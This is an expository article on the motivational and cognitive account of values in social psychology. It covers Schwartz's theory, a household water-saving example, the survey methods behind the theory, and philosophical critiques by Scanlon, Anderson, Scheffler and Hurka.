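# The motivational and cognitive account of values: how values motivate goals, justify actions and rank states of the world

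## What the account says

The motivational and cognitive account of values is a view in social psychology about how values affect what people think and do. A value, in this sense, is something that a person or group treats as important in judging and choosing, such as fairness, security or sustainability. On this account, values are motivational because they move people to set goals, and cognitive because people hold them as beliefs and use them as standards for judging actions and comparing outcomes. Psychologists developed the view over most of the twentieth century, and some computer scientists have since adopted it as a starting point for designing systems that respect the values of the people they affect.

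A household that values sustainability might consider fitting a water-saving shower head. Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues (2021) simulated such choices in *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents*, using data from Barcelona. They assumed that an ordinary shower head delivers 12 litres a minute, and that one with an aerator, which mixes air into the water, delivers 6 and costs €20. At those rates, someone who takes six six-minute showers a week would use 432 litres a week with the ordinary head and 216 with the water-saving one.

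The computer scientists Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, state the account as six short claims. For the household they come to this:

- Values motivate goals. Because its members value sustainability, the household sets out to halve the water it uses for showering.
- Values justify actions. If a visitor asks why anyone would replace a shower head that worked perfectly well, the members can answer by citing sustainability.
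- Values legitimise goals. Sustainability makes halving the water an acceptable thing to aim at, even in the eyes of a family member who has no wish to do it.
- Values serve as criteria for preferring one state of the world to another. A state of the world is a description of how things stand at a moment, in the respects that matter for the choice. By the standard of sustainability, the 216-litre week is better than the 432-litre week.
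- Values are contextual. Sustainability may come down to litres in a dry city, and to the energy that heats the water in a rainy one.
- Several values may apply at once, and they may conflict. The new shower may be less comfortable, and €20 is €20.

A footnote in the same paper links some of these claims in a short derivation. It concerns online institutions, meaning regulated platforms such as Uber or Amazon, where a finite list of observable facts fixes the state at any time. Each value *v* gives a preference relation *P<sub>v</sub>* on the set *S* of possible states, which orders them by how well they do with respect to *v*. Designers can choose some of the states that rank high in *P<sub>v</sub>* as the goals of that value, *G<sub>v</sub>*. Each goal in *G<sub>v</sub>* is itself a state, so it also has a place in the preference relation of every other value *w*, though it need not be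 a goal of *w*. The halved water bill is a goal for sustainability, but it also has a place in the ordering by comfort, probably a low one. Two values conflict when their orderings rank the same pair of states differently.

The derivation yields only a set of candidate goals, drawn from preferences between states. At that step, Noriega and colleagues also assume that people will feel moved to pursue those goals and that pursuing them is acceptable.

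### A standard view, and where it came from

Noriega and colleagues call their list "rather standard" and compatible with the work of Shalom Schwartz, the social psychologist whose theory of values is the most widely used in the field. Their description is fair, since Schwartz writes in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) of a consensus on how to conceive of basic values that has emerged gradually since the 1950s, through several definitions.

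In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) credits the first psychological theory of values to Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, who proposed in 1931 that a person's values are the key to their personality. They held that a value combines an interest, which starts and sustains behaviour, with an evaluative attitude, which shapes how someone perceives and rates things. Psychologists usually remember Allport's definition as the motivational one, although it included evaluation from the start.

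In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined values as conceptions of the desirable that influence what people choose. He distinguished the desirable, which is what people think they ought to want, from the desired, which is what they do want. In Williams and Albert's encyclopedia article *Values*, the sociologist Robin Williams calls this one of the more widely accepted definitions in social science but finds it narrow because it excludes values that concern only pleasure. Under Kluckhohn's definition, a taste for long hot showers is a value only if the person also thinks they ought to want them. Schwartz later included hedonism in his list of basic values.

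In 1973, Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite, whether for oneself or for society. He thought that everyone has the same 36 values and that people differ in how they rank them. Half are terminal values, which are desirable end states such as self-respect, and half are instrumental values, which are preferable ways of behaving such as courage. Steinert points out that this definition already ties values to justification. A person can defend a course of action by citing the belief that it is preferable, but not by citing a bare urge.

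In 1992, Schwartz defined values as beliefs about desirable goals, which hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. This definition joined two strands, motive and belief, which is why the account is called "motivational and cognitive".

The two accounts are compatible but not identical. In a recent summary, Schwartz (2022) also lists six features of values, but not the same six. Schwartz includes that values are bound up with feeling and that people order them by importance, both of which Noriega and colleagues (2023) leave out. The difference that is hardest to reconcile is that Schwartz says values transcend specific situations, while Noriega and colleagues describe them as contextual. These can both be true if a value stays the same across settings while its relevance to a choice, or what it means in practice, changes. Schwartz allows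 for the change in relevance, since in that theory a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context and important to the person. But "contextual" could also mean that a value's importance changes from one setting to the next, which is a stronger claim, and the word alone doesn't make clear which is meant.

### Variants of the list

The list has changed from paper to paper. *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, written by the same four authors a year earlier, used Rokeach's terms, "terminal values" and "instrumental values", instead. In that paper, terminal values motivate the objectives of a system's stakeholders, and instrumental values determine the means. Its example is a railway company that sells tickets online. The company's objective is to sell enough seats to recover its investment, and one of the terminal values behind it is the good done when people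 take the train instead of less ecological transport.

Noriega later wrote two more versions of the account with Enric Plaza. *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* combines motivating and legitimising into one claim, drops the claim that values justify actions, and adds that actions change the state of the world and so promote, demote or protect values. *Four Settings and a Proposal* keeps the combined claim, leaves out the claim about actions, and adds that values are hierarchical.

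| Claim about values | Noriega and colleagues | *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* | *Four Settings and a Proposal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| They motivate goals | Yes | Yes, in one claim with legitimising | Yes, in one claim with legitimising |
| They legitimise goals | Yes | Yes, in one claim with motivating | Yes, in one claim with motivating |
| They justify actions | Yes | No | No |
| They determine preferences between states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
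| They are contextual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They may conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions promote, demote or protect them | No | Yes | No |
| They are hierarchic | No | No | Yes |

Both later papers refer to six assumptions but list only five, so the omission of "justify actions" may be a mistake. It still matters, because without that claim the natural way left to defend an action is to point to the state it brings about. That defense works for the shower, but less well for someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would have done no harm.

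The claim that values form a hierarchy also goes beyond the claim that they conflict, since two values can conflict without either ranking above the other. The psychologists disagree about how strict the hierarchy is. Steinert reports that Rokeach took every value to rank above or below every other, while Schwartz allows that two or more may matter equally to the same person.

### Values and their neighbours

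Much of the argument over the account depends on words that people ordinarily use loosely, including "value". Steinert distinguishes value in the singular, a quality that an object has or that someone attributes to it, from values in the plural, the broad goals, principles or ideals that people consider important. Williams similarly distinguishes the rating that someone gives a thing from the standard behind that rating. For example, "This shower head is worth the money" is a rating, and the standard behind it may be sustainability.

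A held value is a fact about the person or group that holds it, and is distinct from what is actually good. People have held racial purity as a value with great conviction, but it was not good. The account is about held values, and whether they can still justify actions depends on how one understands the claim that they do.

A goal is a specific condition that someone aims to bring about or keep, which makes it more definite than a value. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose view Steinert summarises, held that people never reach their values, because values are ideals. Fairness, for example, guides what people do but is never fully achieved. Similarly, the household can reach its goal of 216 litres a week, but it cannot finish being sustainable. Not everyone separates the two terms this way. Schwartz describes values as referring to desirable goals, and Rokeach's terminal values are end states.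 From here on, "goal" has the narrower meaning.

Norms are rules that tell particular people what to do or not do in given circumstances. A city's requirement that new housing have water-saving fittings is a norm. One value can support many norms, as Williams observes, and one norm can serve several values. The rule on fittings, for example, might protect both sustainability and the security of the water supply. An attitude has a particular object, so someone can value sustainability and still dislike a particular water-saving shower head because it dribbles.

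A preference compares options and need not rest on any value, as when someone likes the chrome finish better than the white. A value-based preference is narrower, measuring how much better one state is than another for a given person with respect to a given value. It can conflict with what the person prefers overall. The household may rank the 216-litre week higher on sustainability but keep the old shower after also considering comfort.

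The last distinction is between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and so can justify it. Perello-Moragues and colleagues, for example, give each of their simulated households one of four value profiles. "Clients" and "techno-solutionists" want to save money, while "committed" and "environmentalist" households want to save water. A client household and a committed household can fit the same shower head for different motivating reasons, one to cut its bill and the other to save water. But the shower head saves the same amount of water in both homes, so if saving water is a good reason to fit it, both households have that normative reason.

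A value does not determine the action either. Environmentalist households in the model consider only changing their habits, not buying new appliances. If they cut their showers from six minutes to three under the old shower head, they get down to the same 216 litres. Someone who sees only the shower head, or only the water meter, cannot tell which value motivated the household. Asking may not help much, because Schwartz thinks people are rarely conscious of how values influence their everyday decisions. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) likewise allows that a value can affect a choice without being an explicit part of the decision.

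### Claims of different kinds

The six claims look alike on the page, each a short sentence about values, but they are not all claims of the same sort.

The claim that values motivate goals is causal. If it is true, a household that came to care more about sustainability would, other things equal, set itself different goals. Observation and experiment can provide evidence for or against this, but the simulation cannot, because it assumes the link from value profile to behaviour. Perello-Moragues and colleagues concede that evidence for a clear-cut causal path from values to actual decisions is hard to find.

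The claims that values justify actions and legitimise goals can be read descriptively or normatively. On the descriptive reading, they describe what people do when they defend themselves or judge others. Schwartz, for example, writes that people decide what is "justified or illegitimate" by the possible consequences for the values they cherish. Steinert's remark that people take values to be reasons, but seldom justify an action by citing a character trait, is also descriptive. Psychologists can check such statements by observing people and asking them questions. The normative reading is much bolder. It holds that a value really does make an action right or a goal acceptable, which no survey could show. The 2023 paper does not specify which reading is meant, and the descriptive one is much easier to defend.

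The claim that values serve as criteria for ranking states concerns the structure of preference. It requires each value to rank states consistently, so if sustainability ranks state A above B and B above C, it must not rank C above A. A household could meet this requirement perfectly without ever acting on its ranking. The claim about conflict is also structural, because it means that different values may rank the same states differently. The claim about context concerns how much all of this varies with the setting.

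The claims differ in kind, so one can hold where another fails. Perello-Moragues and colleagues mention ornamental gardens as a use of water that enhances social status. Someone who values status may be strongly motivated to keep such a garden green through a drought, but that value does not make the goal legitimate. In the water-use example in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, a city adopts a target for average water use per person in the name of sustainability, and Noriega and Plaza note that a particular household may not care about sustainability. The value may then legitimise the city's goal without motivating that household to meet it.

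Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. Suppose a survey found that people who rate sustainability highly own more water-saving showers. That would give some support to the claim about motivation, though people might have bought the shower first and emphasized the value later. It would not show that their purchases were justified, or that they could consistently rank a hundred possible states of the city's water supply.

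## The case for the account: values as beliefs that carry motives

These claims differ in kind, but they fit together if, as psychologists propose, a single state of mind can motivate goals, justify actions and rank states of the world. Someone who values sustainability believes that it is worth pursuing and also has feelings about it. That belief can prompt a goal, favour one way of reaching that goal, and later serve as the standard for judging the outcome. Schwartz has developed this explanation in detail and tested parts of it with surveys. Two other arguments, one from cognitive science and one from philosophy, support parts of the same view without surveys.

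### Six features

Schwartz lists six features of values. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals that motivate action, apply across situations, serve as standards for choosing and judging, and differ in importance to each person. The sixth feature is that almost any action involves several values, so their relative importance, rather than the strength of any one, guides what people do. The feeling matters as much as the belief. A person who values sustainability disapproves of waste and is also bothered by a running tap.

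Schwartz adds that people become aware of their values mainly when an action would serve one value they cherish and harm another. The household may not think about sustainability until saving water would mean someone has to give up a long shower.

In Schwartz's theory, feeling is part of a value, so nothing else has to turn the belief into a motive. This answers the objection that beliefs alone don't move anyone. A person can, for example, believe that Barcelona is dry and do nothing about it. But including feeling also makes the link between values and motivation partly a matter of definition. If someone sincerely says that honesty matters but never feels anything about it, the theory doesn't count honesty as one of that person's values. The theory therefore needs support from predictions that could turn out false, and most of those concern how values relate to one another.

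### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz's overview *Basic Human Values* explains its list of values by three requirements that all people face: they have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive and do reasonably well. People need words for these requirements to meet them together, and values are those words. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third requirements, since dealings run smoothly and groups hold together only if people restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealing with others.

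Because everyone faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognise the same ten basic values, though not to rank them in the same way. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the ten into narrower values.

| Basic value | What it aims at | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
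| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Not divided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
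| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Not divided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Societal concern; nature; tolerance |

Two additions, face (protecting one's public image) and humility, bring the number to nineteen. The household's concern for sustainability belongs under the nature subtype of universalism, and its liking for a long hot shower under hedonism.

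Deriving the values from three requirements gives the list some support, but requirements this broad could probably yield several different lists. Schwartz therefore had researchers in 18 countries add survey items that mattered in their own culture and that they thought might be missing. The added items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared. Schwartz accepts that no test can settle whether the list is complete. Health, for example, seems to belong with security, but in 45% of 255 samples people's ratings of it did not group with security at all. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures.

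### The circle and what it predicts

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the motives grow more opposed the farther apart the values are around the circle. Tradition and conformity share one slice, with tradition on the outside.

Two oppositions summarise how the values relate. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour openness to change, oppose security, conformity and tradition, which favour keeping things as they are. Power and achievement, which favour one's own interests, oppose benevolence and universalism, which favour the interests of others. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-interest. Schwartz adds that some values, such as security and conformity, help people cope with anxiety, while others, such as stimulation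 and universalism, express motives free of anxiety.

Values may conflict, and the circle identifies which ones will. A single act can seldom serve two opposite values, because hours spent seeking a promotion, for example, are not available for helping a friend. Seeking that promotion can easily serve two neighbouring values, such as achievement and power. People can still hold opposite values, but they pursue them through different acts, at different times or in different settings.

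From the beginning, Schwartz described the circle as a continuum on which any boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The nineteen values divide the same continuum more finely, which sometimes reveals differences that a single score for a broader value, such as security, would hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued security in society were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but valuing personal security did not predict this view.

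### How the circle comes out of people's ratings

The evidence for the circle starts with questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", by how important each is "as a guiding principle in MY life". The scale runs from −1 (opposed to one's values) to 7 (of supreme importance). It has more points for important values than for opposed ones because people regard most values as at least mildly important.

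Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire as an alternative for children, the elderly and people not schooled in abstract thinking. It describes 40 people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" for each one. The questionnaire need not use the word "value". The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits.

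Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers identify a person's priorities by subtracting that person's average rating from each answer. A 6 for protecting nature indicates a higher priority for someone who averages 4 than for someone who averages 6.

To draw the circle, researchers first calculate how similarly people rate each pair of items. A technique called multidimensional scaling then plots each item as a point on a flat map, placing items closer together the more similarly people rate them. If people who care about tradition also tend to care about obedience but not about adventure, tradition and obedience will be near each other and adventure will be far from both. Finally, the researchers draw boundaries around the points that belong to each value and check whether the regions are in the predicted order.

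The procedure leaves researchers some freedom. For instance, they may bend the boundaries to fit a region around its points. In the 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues also dropped 9 of their 57 items for fitting poorly before they drew the maps, and they started the calculation from the circle they expected to find. A neutral starting point gave very similar results, which removes the most serious worry, that the choice of starting point had produced the circle.

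In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz reported support for the structure from samples in 67 nations. For the refinement, Schwartz and colleagues re-examined maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, then collected new data from 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. About two thirds of the new participants were university students, and all the samples were convenience samples.

In 12 of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values formed separate regions. The four broad groups (openness, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence) appeared in every sample.

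The finer order held up less well. The theory places universalism next to self-direction, and benevolence next to conformity and tradition. Universalism and benevolence had swapped places in almost all the new samples, and in about half of the earlier samples that used the portraits. Both values belong to the group concerned with others, so the swap doesn't change the main oppositions. But it seems to weaken the theory's reasons for the original order, such as the intellectual openness that tolerance shares with independent thought.

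The distances on the maps come from comparisons between people, but Schwartz explains them by a conflict that each person experiences when acting. The pattern could also have arisen without this conflict. For example, parents who teach their children to respect tradition may not praise adventure, and the children could then grow up rating tradition high and adventure low without ever feeling torn between them.

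Another way to test the circle is to correlate the values with something outside the questionnaire. If the circle is right, a trait or circumstance that correlates most strongly with one value should correlate less and less with the others as one moves away from that value in either direction. Schwartz tested this with age, using European Social Survey data from about 35,000 people in 20 countries. Tradition had the highest correlation with age, at 0.33. In one direction around the circle, the correlations were 0.32 for conformity, 0.26 for security, −0.09 for power, −0.26 for achievement, −0.33 for hedonism and −0.37 for stimulation. In the other direction, they were 0.13 for benevolence, 0.15 for universalism, −0.08 for self-direction and again −0.37 for stimulation. Apart from the slight rise from benevolence to universalism, this is the predicted pattern, and there would be no reason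 to expect it if the values were ten unrelated desires.

### From a value to an action

The circle describes how values are arranged, but not how they lead people to act. To explain that, Schwartz describes a sequence of several linking processes.

A value has to become active before it can affect behaviour. Situations usually activate values, as when a job offer makes someone think of achievement or a car accident makes them think of security. Even seeing related words in a puzzle can activate a value. The more important a value is to someone, the more easily it comes to mind. For the household, the trigger might be a letter from the water company about low reservoirs.

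The belief becomes a motive in the next step, which draws on the psychologist Norman Feather's 1995 proposal that values give possible actions a valence, a power to attract or repel. Needs do this too, as when hunger makes bread attractive. A value is general and lasting, whereas a valence belongs to a particular option as a particular person sees it at the time. The same challenging job offer can have a positive valence for someone who values stimulation and a negative one for someone who values security. In the household, the idea of a 216-litre week becomes appealing and the old shower head starts to look wasteful. Schwartz thinks this reaction is often an automatic feeling that involves no deliberate weighing of consequences.

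Values also affect what people notice. One member of the household might look for the flow rate on the packaging, while another wonders whether the spray will rinse out shampoo. Even if both notice both things, they may weigh them differently.

The household then has to form a goal. Schwartz hardly treats this as a separate step, because important values are already standing goals in the theory. But the household still has to settle on something definite, such as the 216-litre week.

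The household then needs a plan. A new shower head and shorter showers would save the same amount of water, so the members must use values other than sustainability to choose between them. If they care more about comfort than about €20, they will buy the shower head. Schwartz adds that people plan more thoroughly for values they rank highly, and that planning helps them persist because it draws their attention to the advantages of their chosen action and makes them more confident that they can carry it out. A family that has planned thoroughly is less likely to put the old shower head back if the new one disappoints them at first.

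Finally, the family can use the same value to judge the result. Suppose everyone likes the new shower head so much that they start taking twelve-minute showers. Six of those at 6 litres a minute use 432 litres, as much as before. A mere desire for a water-saving shower head would be satisfied, but by the standard of sustainability the family has achieved nothing. If its members hold that value, they have a reason to be dissatisfied and try something else.

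The sequence is plausible, and Schwartz cites experiments in which activating a value changed what people did. The sequence also shows how one value could be both a motive and a standard, which is the main thing the account needs to explain.

### Evaluations cut off from their purpose

The cognitive scientists Miceli and Castelfranchi (1989), in *A cognitive approach to values*, reached a related view by asking what sort of mental object a value is. They started from ordinary evaluations, which Consoli (2019), who uses their later work, describes as beliefs about "what is good for what". For example, "an aerator is good for saving water" names a thing and a goal it is supposed to serve, and anyone can test the claim by timing how long a tap takes to fill a bucket with and without the aerator.

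Miceli and Castelfranchi define a value as a "cut off" evaluation, one that has lost the part specifying what the thing is good for. When people call altruism a value, they mean that altruism is good, but they don't specify what it is good for, and they may not know.

This small change explains several things people have noticed about values. Nobody can falsify "sustainability is good" the way they can falsify a claim about an aerator, because the sentence doesn't name a result to check. It also leaves open how much sustainability is enough and what counts as sustainable.

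The definition also helps explain the authority of values. "Good for saving water" matters only to people who want to save water, but without the stated purpose, the claim no longer seems to depend on what anyone wants and begins to resemble a norm. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2000) add in a later chapter, *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction*, that values are terminal. The household can say that the shower head is for sustainability, but it may have no answer if asked what sustainability is for.

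Desires don't have these features. A visitor who hears "We want to use less water" learns something about the household but gets no reason to agree. The visitor can accept or dispute "Sustainability is good", and the household can apply it to flights or packaging that it has never thought about. Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that values are useful in thinking because they have this generality and can generate new evaluations. The analysis helps explain why people cite values rather than desires to justify themselves.

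It does not show that the justification is good. The purpose may be missing because it is too obvious to mention, because people have forgotten it, or because there never was a decent one.

Schwartz tells values apart by the goal each one expresses, whereas Miceli and Castelfranchi define a value by a missing goal. These views are in some tension, but they may concern different goals. The household aims at sustainability, and the missing goal is whatever sustainability is good for. Schwartz's three requirements could often supply that goal. For example, someone may regard conformity as simply good and never consider that it helps groups hold together.

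*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) offers a mathematical model of how an evaluation might lose its purpose. In the model, people start with experiences that feel good or bad by nature, such as food, pain and admiration, and then infer which general aim would best lead to the good ones across the situations they expect to face. They pick the aim *v* with the highest *P*(*v* | reward), which is the probability of that aim given that life will turn out rewarding.

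Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, luxury and philosophy, which score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Conquest begins as a means, but once Alexander has settled on it he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking is more likely to be rewarding (0.6) than rallying the nobles (0.4). Rigoli made up the numbers to illustrate the theory, so the example shows only that people could form values this way and is not evidence that they do.

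### Why an agent needs values to choose its goals

The philosopher John Pollock started by asking what any agent would need in order to decide what to do. In his *Evaluative Cognition*, an agent uses values both to select goals and to decide which plans to adopt.

An agent in a complex world needs goals. Some planning programs do without them by assigning a value to every complete state of the world and working out which course of action leads to the best ones, but this works only in very simple surroundings. If just 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered, they would combine into 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is a trillion times Pollock's figure for the number of elementary particles in the universe. No agent could store a policy for all of those. It has to pick out a few features of the world that it can change and that tend to make the whole better,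 and these become its goals. To pick them, it must already have some way of evaluating features.

An agent also needs evaluations to judge plans, because a plan has effects besides reaching its goal. Pollock imagines someone who wants a bowl of vanilla ice cream and can get it from a friend only by eating a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal, but it's a bad plan. Similarly, the household could reach its goal of 216 litres by taking half its showers next door, which would halve its meter reading but leave the city's water use unchanged.

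Pollock also asks how an agent could store all these evaluations. A complete ranking would be as unmanageable as a complete policy, so Pollock suggests that the agent stores numbers for simple features and adds them up. If *P* and *Q* are two features, the agent assumes that

*V*(*P* and *Q*) = *V*(*P*) + *V*(*Q*)

unless it has stored a separate number for the combination, as it would for ice cream after a pickle. If saving water is worth 5 to the household and spending €20 costs it 2, doing both is worth 3. In Pollock's example, this shrinks the store from 2<sup>300</sup> entries to about 300. The saving is possible only if features usually contribute the same amount whatever else is going on, and Pollock argues that people can reasonably assume so until they learn otherwise, just as they do when reasoning about causes. The result looks a good deal like a set of values: a modest number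 of general evaluations that a person can apply to situations they have never met.

Pollock argues that a list of desires cannot replace values, because desires can be mistaken and an agent needs some standard for finding this out. In one example, a woman longs to travel abroad, finally goes, and hates it. She had overlooked the tedious flights. A theory that includes only desires can explain this mistake, because her desire to travel rested on a false belief about how to get other things she wanted. But she also wanted to eat foreign food, knew what that involved, and was wrong about whether she would like it, so that desire was itself mistaken. People can also lack a desire for something they would enjoy. Pollock reports always enjoying skiing but often feeling no desire to go.

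This supports the idea that evaluations underlie goals and can correct them, but it gives less support to the idea that those evaluations are beliefs. For Pollock, the final standard is a feeling, which is how much people like their situation, corrected for any mistaken beliefs they have about it. The correction addresses Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could make someone feel that they had achieved their life's ambition when they had not. Pollock also says this sense of "value" may not be the one other value theorists have in mind.

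Pollock measures how good a course of action is by adding up how much the agent would like its situation over the rest of its life. If the household saves water for people who will live in Barcelona a century from now, the saving can count only through how the household's present members feel while they are alive. Schwartz's universalism has no such limit, because someone can believe that future people's welfare matters whether or not thinking about it ever makes them feel better.

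## Three rival views of what values do

Pollock grounds values in feeling and Schwartz in belief, but both think that values move people and give them a way of comparing outcomes. Other writers doubt one or both of these claims. Some philosophers hold that valuing something mostly means seeing reasons to treat it in certain ways, and that comparing outcomes is a minor part. Some psychologists suspect that people use values mostly to defend choices they have made on other grounds. Many economists explain choice with preferences alone, without asking what explains those preferences.

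### Valuing as responding to reasons

Suppose Ben knows a secret about his old friend Anna. At a dinner, he realises that telling it would end their friendship but amuse the two strangers beside him so much that both would become his friends. Nobody would say that Ben showed how much he values friendship by telling it. But if friendship is a value, and values rank states of the world, then telling the secret seems to lead to the better state, because Ben would have two friendships instead of one.

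The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people who value friendship see reasons above all to be good friends: to be loyal, to care about their friends' interests, and to stay in touch. They also have some reason to make new friends, and perhaps to encourage friendship among other people. But those reasons are secondary, and they don't justify betraying a friend even when that is the only way to promote friendship. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, sets out this argument and then tries to answer it.

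Scanlon argues against the view that only states of affairs have value and that the only fitting response to value is to bring about more of it. He finds this plausible for pleasure and pain but not for friendship or scientific knowledge. He bases his argument on the theory that to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to behave in certain ways towards it. In Anna and Ben's friendship, Anna's trust and their years together give Ben his reasons, and someone who says "friendship is valuable" is only reporting that such reasons exist.

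Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, had attacked the same view in 1993 by pointing to the many ways people value things. They respect strangers, love their children, admire paintings and use tools, and each of these involves different feelings and conduct. As Piper (1996) explains in *Making Sense of Value*, Anderson takes valuing a person or thing for its own sake to be a complex of favourable attitudes. Parents who love a child are proud when the child does well and alarmed when the child is in danger. If they felt the pride but only mild regret at the danger, they could not properly claim to value the child at all.

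A ranking cannot easily express these differences, because it records only that one thing is better than another, and loving something is not the same as admiring it more. Anderson concludes that most states of affairs matter only because of the people, animals, communities and things they concern. Parents, for example, want a sick child to recover because they love the child. Similarly, the 216-litre week might matter to a household because its members care about a river and the people who drink from it.

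Anderson also thinks that what it makes sense to do now depends on the past. Someone may cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her, and it would make sense for her to stop if the two became enemies. An identical bracelet from a shop would never have meant anything to her. This poses a difficulty for the motivational and cognitive account, since the two bracelets may look the same in a description of the world at a single moment. Noriega and colleagues could add this history to the state as another fact. But they would already have to know how people value things in order to know which parts of the past to include.

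Samuel Scheffler describes what valuing involves for the person who does it. Garthoff, in *Equality and Tradition*, a review of Scheffler's essays, reports that Scheffler treats valuing as a distinctive attitude, which is neither just desiring something nor just believing it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out Scheffler's four conditions for valuing something for its own sake. The person must:

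- believe that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- be prone to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
- be disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- be disposed to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

Someone who values going to the opera, for instance, thinks it worthwhile. They are thrilled by a great finale and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and they feel no embarrassment about either reaction. They also give opera some priority when planning the week. This view is close to Schwartz's description of values as beliefs tied to feeling, but it differs in that none of its four conditions requires comparing states of the world. An opera lover can meet them all without having any opinion on whether a world with more opera houses would be better.

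Kubala accepts the last three conditions but rejects the first. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks that professional sport is a waste of time, but he gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the players and is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. He thinks these reactions are appropriate, yet he still denies that following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala argues that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, much as people can be devoted to a trashy television show. Even if someone replied that Rafael must believe it deep down, the only evidence for that belief would be his emotions and behaviour, so these would still explain why he counts as valuing football.

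If Kubala is right, the belief is not essential to valuing. That would matter for the account, because Rafael's enthusiasm moves him but gives him no way to justify his evenings at the pub. The example is less convincing for the broad ideals that Schwartz studies. It is hard to imagine someone who cares about fairness for years, thinks it appropriate to care, and sincerely denies that fairness is good. Scanlon, Anderson and Scheffler are also partly discussing a different subject from Schwartz. They write mostly about valuing particular things, such as a friend or a pursuit, and someone could value a friend in their sense while also holding benevolence as a guiding principle in his.

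They do disagree about Ben, and here Hurka carefully defends ranking. He starts from the idea that friendship consists largely in caring about the good things in a friend's life, such as happiness and success. From Ben's point of view, these count for more in Anna's life than in a stranger's because he and Anna share a history. Hurka adds that caring about something is always worth less than the thing itself, perhaps a quarter as much.

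Suppose, for example, that from Ben's point of view Anna's happiness is worth 12 and a stranger's is worth 4, while his friendship with Anna is worth 3 and a new friendship with a stranger is worth 1. If Ben tells the secret, he loses 3 and gains 2 from two new friendships, even before counting the hurt to Anna, which matters more than the friendship. So he can rank the outcomes and still keep the secret. With four strangers at the table, the new friendships would be worth more than the old one, and Ben would have to count Anna's hurt to rank keeping the secret higher. Hurka accepts that the priority of existing friends is not absolute, but adds that a defender of ranking can also recognise separate rules against lying and cheating.

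This defence seems to work only if each person has their own ranking. In their derivation, Noriega and colleagues give each value a single ordering of states, *P<sub>v</sub>*, without specifying whose point of view it reflects. The designer of a social network who measured friendship by counting friends would therefore have to rank Ben's indiscretion above his silence. Adding the person to the ordering, as *P<sub>v,i</sub>* for person *i*, would fix this but require a separate ordering for every user.

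Hurka also objects that Scanlon gives the wrong picture of a friend's motives if friends must derive their reasons from valuing friendship. A good friend who sees Anna in pain wants to relieve her pain, and someone who helped mainly to honour the friendship would be rather self-indulgent. The same objection applies to the claim that values motivate goals, if that means people act with the value in mind. Schwartz can avoid it because, in his theory, values usually influence people without their noticing.

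Unforeseeable accidents give another reason to keep some ranking of states. *Value Theory* (2014) points out that the pain they cause is bad even though nobody acted wrongly. Scanlon and Anderson could answer that people have reason to regret such accidents and to help the victims. But it is hard to see why anyone should regret the accidents unless they make things worse.

Scanlon and Anderson deny that values are mainly criteria for preferring one state of the world to another. They would also revise the claim that values motivate goals, since Ben can be loyal to Anna for decades without aiming at any particular state of the world. They don't dispute the claims about context and conflict.

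They take the claims about justification and legitimacy more seriously than most psychologists do, because they require the reasons to be good ones. Anderson's test is whether other people would endorse a way of valuing after an open discussion. That discussion must include everyone competent, give them equal authority to criticise, and require them to apply their reasons consistently. Piper objects that this asks too much. Someone who has lived on the margins of three communities may have sound reasons for valuing solitude and silence that none of the three could appreciate, and societies may depend on such people to change their values. A 1995 review in *Hypatia* of Anderson's book, *Value in Ethics and Economics*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the test cannot rule out racism as easily as Anderson sometimes implies. Together these objections suggest that agreement is an unreliable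 guide to whether a value justifies anything, but neither gives much reason to return to the view that values rank states of the world.

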